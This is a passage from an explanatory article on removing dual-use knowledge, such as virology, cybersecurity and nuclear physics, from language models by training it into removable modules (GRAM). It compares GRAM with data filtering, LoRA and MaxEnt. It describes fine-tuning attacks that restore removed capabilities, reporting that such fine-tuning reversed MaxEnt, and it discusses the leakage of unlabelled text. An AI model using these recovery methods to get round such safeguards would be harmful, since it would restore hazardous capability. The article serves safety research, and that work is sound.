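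| Half with, half without | 1.138 | 1.138 | 0.805 |
| Always with the neuron | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1 |

The best $k$ minimises the average squared error. Training on both cases gives a $k$ that fits neither exactly but avoids the largest error, which occurs when someone removes a neuron that was always present.

The claim that the scale matters in the real models is an inference. Roland and colleagues explain the results by interference from the modules and the core's dependence on them, and their loss measurements can't separate a change in scale from a change in what the modules write. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ is 1, training on general text always updates a module too, so some general knowledge may move into the modules and be lost when they are removed. In the larger models, Roland and colleagues set $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0.2, so the core mostly trains alone but still trains with each module occasionally.

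### Comparison with data filtering

The usual standard for removal is a model that never saw the unwanted text. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a separate filtered model for each of five configurations and compared them with a single GRAM model. They also tested LoRA adapters, trained on top of a model that had seen only general stories, and MaxEnt, which makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The compute ratios were:

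| Method | General | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, so a ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is not as high as it may look. GRAM's results are close to filtering's in every column. Fine-tuning on a few stories almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt.

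#### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code, each contributed about 40 million tokens. Every MLP had 6,400 core neurons and four modules of 640 neurons each.

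GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. To test whether the removed knowledge would return, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning mostly restored the knowledge MaxEnt had removed. The attack used only 1.3% as much text on each subject as the model had originally seen, so it is weak evidence about an attacker with far more data. Roland and colleagues expect such an attacker to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model.

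LoRA adapters performed about as well as GRAM in this test. This is expected, because their base model never saw the sensitive text and already worked without the adapters. The type of added component seems to matter little. When Roland and colleagues trained small MLPs and LoRA adapters by the same method at 100 million parameters, the two gave similar results. The differences between training methods were larger.

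The two methods gave different results when several components were combined. With all four modules on, GRAM's performance on virology was the same as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four on. Summing four LoRA adapters worsened performance on every subject. GRAM's success is surprising if later layers can handle only the residual streams they were trained on. Perhaps each module adds little to the residual stream on text outside its own subject. Consistent with this, gradually turning up a single module didn't change performance on general text. Roland and colleagues say they don't yet have a clear explanation.

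#### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only virology retained. In larger models, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was lower, and fine-tuning restored less. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language, which helps on every subject, while larger ones also learn specialised facts that general text doesn't contain.

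This trend is encouraging but easy to overstate. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work. The fine-tuning attack used the same amount of text at every size, an amount that was smaller relative to the training data of the larger models. Each method was run only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

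The largest GRAM model did better on virology than the trend predicted, apparently for a technical reason. Training usually adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, this let gradients from general text leak into the modules' updates, and Roland and colleagues compensated by showing the models the sensitive text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they kept the gradients apart but forgot to reduce the extra text. A module's value depends heavily on which gradients reach it. In a test at 200 million parameters, separating the gradients raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left it almost unchanged on removed ones.

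### Text without labels

A developer who needed only one reduced model could leave the unwanted text out of training if every document had a correct label. But labels are often wrong or missing, and a filtered model learns from every unwanted document the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish capability to measure how much unlabelled Spanish text affects the result. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Those tokens equal 0.7% of the unlabelled text, which is the measure of leakage into the remaining weights. In their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish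 was unlabelled, while smaller models leaked more.

Cloud and colleagues call the underlying effect absorption. Once labelled text has taught the reserved components something useful, they also help to predict similar text without labels. This reduces the prediction errors, which weakens the gradient that would teach the other components the same thing. The gradient $a\,g$ may also contribute to absorption, because a neuron that already responds strongly to Spanish has a large activation $a$ on a Spanish story, so its output row changes more than that of a neuron that barely responds. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, when changes were measured relative to the size of the weights.

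Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with half the labels missing, in models with 400 million parameters. On unlabelled text, they ran all modules and updated all weights. After they removed the modules, the compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The missing labels were random in this test. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of document, and then the modules would have few labelled examples from which to start absorbing it.

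Knowledge can end up in removable neurons even if no mask blocks any gradient. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons, which ran on every article, and a pool of 8,000 others, of which 100 ran on any given article. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picked the 100. Training on other articles overwrites a fact from one article more often in the shared neurons than in the 100 picked for that article, which run on far fewer other articles. Those 100 therefore learn the fact first, leaving little error for the shared neurons to correct.

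To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues ran its text with the 100 neurons of the most similar other article instead of its own. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts that other articles also contain survived, much as in a model retrained without the article. The replacement keeps the number of active neurons the same, so later layers probably receive a residual stream of about the usual size, though the paper doesn't give this as a reason. In a similar experiment with the Harry Potter books, the model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed a conventional unlearning method within 10 steps. Some knowledge leaked into the shared neurons, slightly more when articles had more neurons in common.

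### Overlapping knowledge and untried uses

Some capabilities may be impossible to remove without harming legitimate work. Designing a vaccine and making a pathogen more dangerous draw on much of the same biology. If that biology stays in the core, part of the dangerous capability stays too, and if it moves into a module, removing the module also removes knowledge that legitimate work needs. Filtering has the same problem. The 38% penalty on subjects related to biology in the Wikipedia test suggests how large the side effects can be, although that test used broad subjects.

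Most of the evidence also comes from measuring loss on text. A higher loss on virology papers means the model predicts them less well, but it doesn't show whether someone could still use the model to plan an experiment. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful test of dangerous knowledge. They did confirm that the higher biology loss was spread over many tokens, so a few extreme failures can't account for it.

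A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt, and a sufficiently able model might work it out unaided. A commenter on a post by Roland and colleagues argues that removal would still help, because a company that runs the model can monitor what users supply, and an attacker would need compute to have the model read millions of tokens of virology. The monitoring argument doesn't apply to models that people can download and run themselves.

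Turning such a model into an assistant is another open problem. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning update the weights again, and without similar masks they could store knowledge meant for the modules in the core, or make the core depend on the modules. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.
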